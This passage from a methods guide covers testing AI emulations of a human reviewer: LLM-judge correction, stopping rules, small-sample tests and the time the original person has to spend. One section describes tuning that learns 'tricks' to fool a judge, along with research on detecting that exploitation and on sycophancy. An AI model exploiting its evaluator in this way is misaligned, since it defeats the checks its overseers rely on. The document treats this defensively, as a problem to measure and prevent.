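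The number of human reviews that model ratings can replace depends on R², the share of the variation in human judgments that the judge's ratings can predict. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that with an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews. The builder would still need at least 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, human reviews to match those 200, however many model ratings were added. In the invented example R² is at most about 0.19, so even unlimited model ratings could replace only about a fifth of the reviewer's decisions.

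Real judges may do no better on questions of preference. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot replies in 68% of 39,716 comparisons. If the judge and the people each chose the first reply about half the time, that agreement rate corresponds to an R² of about 0.13.

The method also relies on two conditions that are easy to break. The checked cases must come from the same population as the rest, so a builder can't check only the famous or easy ones. The judge must not have been tuned on the decisions used for the correction. Song and colleagues show that reusing data this way makes the margins too narrow.

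#### Why each round needs a new correction

Suppose another round of tuning raises the judge's average from 90% to 95%. Subtracting the old 25-point correction gives 70%, an apparent gain of five points. But when the builder runs the new version on the 200 decided cases, the judge's agreement score is 96% and the true figure is 61%. The new estimate is 0.95 + (0.61 − 0.96) = 0.60, so tuning has made the emulation five points worse.

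Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw ratings put it 13 points behind, and a correction shared between the two models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a single correction could not suit both. Separate corrections put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

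A judge's accuracy doesn't always change during tuning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), one judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the true accuracy of a small model's answers throughout training, and its average reward never exceeded that accuracy. But the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers for all 25,600 samples in each run.

For an emulation, repeating the correction need not take any of the original's time, because the same recorded decisions serve for every version.

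#### Finding the errors that tuning will exploit

A random sample works well for estimating agreement but badly for finding a judge's rare mistakes. If one output in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a random sample of 200 will miss it about 82% of the time, and tuning may then make the trick common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose looking for such errors in advance. They optimise a model against the uncorrected judge, then sample its outputs, favouring the less likely ones. After experts label these outputs, the labels are used to correct the judge before the real tuning begins. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, this reduced exploitation of the judge, while labelling the original model's typical outputs did not. An emulation builder could likewise tune a disposable copy and inspect what it learns to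 do. Those outputs can't also serve as the random sample for prediction-powered inference, because they are deliberately unrepresentative.

### Can emulations reduce the number of human answers?

Some builders hope that an emulation's answers can replace part of the human data. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using the emulations of 2,058 Americans described earlier. The researchers reconstructed 12 experiments in which each person saw one of two versions of a question. To replace human answers, the emulations had to predict which people would answer above or below the average for the version they saw.

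The emulations could hardly reduce the variance of the estimate, because their median correlation with the people was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the emulations' by 0.94, so the average effect looked realistic, but the correlation was only 0.003. Even in the best experiment, where the correlation was 0.260, the emulations could have reduced the variance by at most 6.7%.

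Wang, Hunt and colleagues then tested whether emulated answers could make up the precision a study would lose by recruiting only 90% of its planned participants. In 500 attempts per experiment, the emulated answers never did so at the studies' real size. Success would have required a correlation of about 0.32.

In a second test that was meant to be easier, six models (including GPT-5.4) predicted how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them. The highest average correlation was 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. Human answers were much better at correcting the models' average error, which for GPT-4.1 mini fell from 47 points to 15 with 25 human answers and to 3.5 with 500. But when the researchers had to use those same few answers to estimate how much weight to give the predictions, the combined estimates were often less precise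 than the human answers alone.

These correlations were measured across people, and differences between one researcher's cases may be easier to predict. The 12 experiments also used emulations built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model.

### When to stop

The builder should write the stopping rules before the first comparison. Reasonable ones are to stop when:

- agreement is as close to the retest ceiling as the checking part can measure;
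- the score has risen for two steps in a row without a rise in agreement, in which case the builder goes back to the setting before those steps;
- any further gain is likely to be too small for the checking part to detect;
- the builder has made the number of comparisons planned at the start.

*AutoRefine* has rules of this kind for its judges. It stops when agreement reaches a target level, when no disagreements remain, or after five rounds.

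The rule about two steps will sometimes stop tuning too early, since chance can hide a real gain. That is usually a small loss compared with continuing to optimise a score that no longer tracks the decisions. Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant is a worse mistake, because frequent checks make it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, a method that accounts for stopping at any time roughly doubled the threshold that a difference had to pass.

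After stopping, the builder runs the chosen setting and the generic baseline on the final part and reports both results. If the emulation is no better than the baseline, more tuning on the same material is unlikely to help. The emulation may need better records of how the original person makes decisions.

### When only 30 decisions exist

Thirty decisions are too few to divide into three parts. If 20% of outcomes change between two settings, only six decisions differ, and a five-to-one split among them could easily be due to chance. For samples this small, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours the mid-p McNemar test over the exact conditional test, which has noticeably less power. Even the mid-p test gives p = 0.125 for a five-to-one split.

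If the original person is available to make 30 new decisions, these are probably best used for a single comparison between two settings, on proposals where the settings disagree. If they disagree on 20% of proposals, those 30 decisions are as informative about the difference between the settings as decisions on 150 ordinary proposals.

If the original is dead or unwilling, the builder can develop the method on a peer with a large public record, using hundreds of the peer's decisions to choose the prompt format, the retrieval method and the amount of tuning. The builder then applies the same method to the original's material and uses the 30 decisions for one final test. This keeps the test fair, though the best settings for the peer may not suit the original.

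Another option is to give the emulation 29 of the decisions, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for all 30. This makes good use of scarce material when the decisions go into a prompt, though a fine-tuned model would need 30 separate training runs. Related cases have to be left out together. Choosing the best of many settings this way still inflates the resulting score, so the builder should compare only two or three.

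With any of these options, the builder should avoid fine-tuning on a judge, since 30 decisions are too few to reveal a moderate loss of agreement. It would also be sensible to have the person being emulated, or a colleague, review important verdicts.

### The cost in the original's time

At ten minutes each, 243 decisions take about 40 hours, but a considered verdict on a proposal might need an hour, which would bring the total to six working weeks. Measuring the retest ceiling on 50 cases adds eight hours at ten minutes each. Old records save most of this time, although the original may have to explain which decisions were really hers.

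Wang, Hunt and colleagues argue that any human answers used to choose or adjust an emulation count toward the total human data it requires. By that count, a seller who used 500 decisions for tuning and 50 for the final test has used 550.

The builder should compare the work of testing the emulation with the work it will do. If the reviewer handles 100 proposals a year, 400 test decisions amount to four years of her normal work. The test is easier to justify if the emulation will handle thousands of proposals, or if several fund managers want her opinion at once. For a smaller job, asking her directly may take less work.

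### Questions for anyone who claims an anchor works

- Does the reported figure compare the emulation's choices with the person's recorded choices, or its text with a description of the person?
- Who made the recorded decisions, and could the emulation or its underlying model have seen them?
- How often does the same model agree with the person when it has no personal material, or a peer's material? How often does the person repeat their own decisions?
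- How many settings did the builder try, and did the reported figure come from cases used only once, after the choice was final?
- How many separate decisions does the figure rest on, and what is its margin of error?
- What happened to agreement at each step as the consistency score rose?
- Did the same judge guide the tuning and supply the result? If real decisions corrected its ratings, did the builder repeat the correction on the final version?
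- Does the figure hold late in a long session, and did the person see the same new evidence as the emulation?
- How many hours did the person spend on tuning and testing together?
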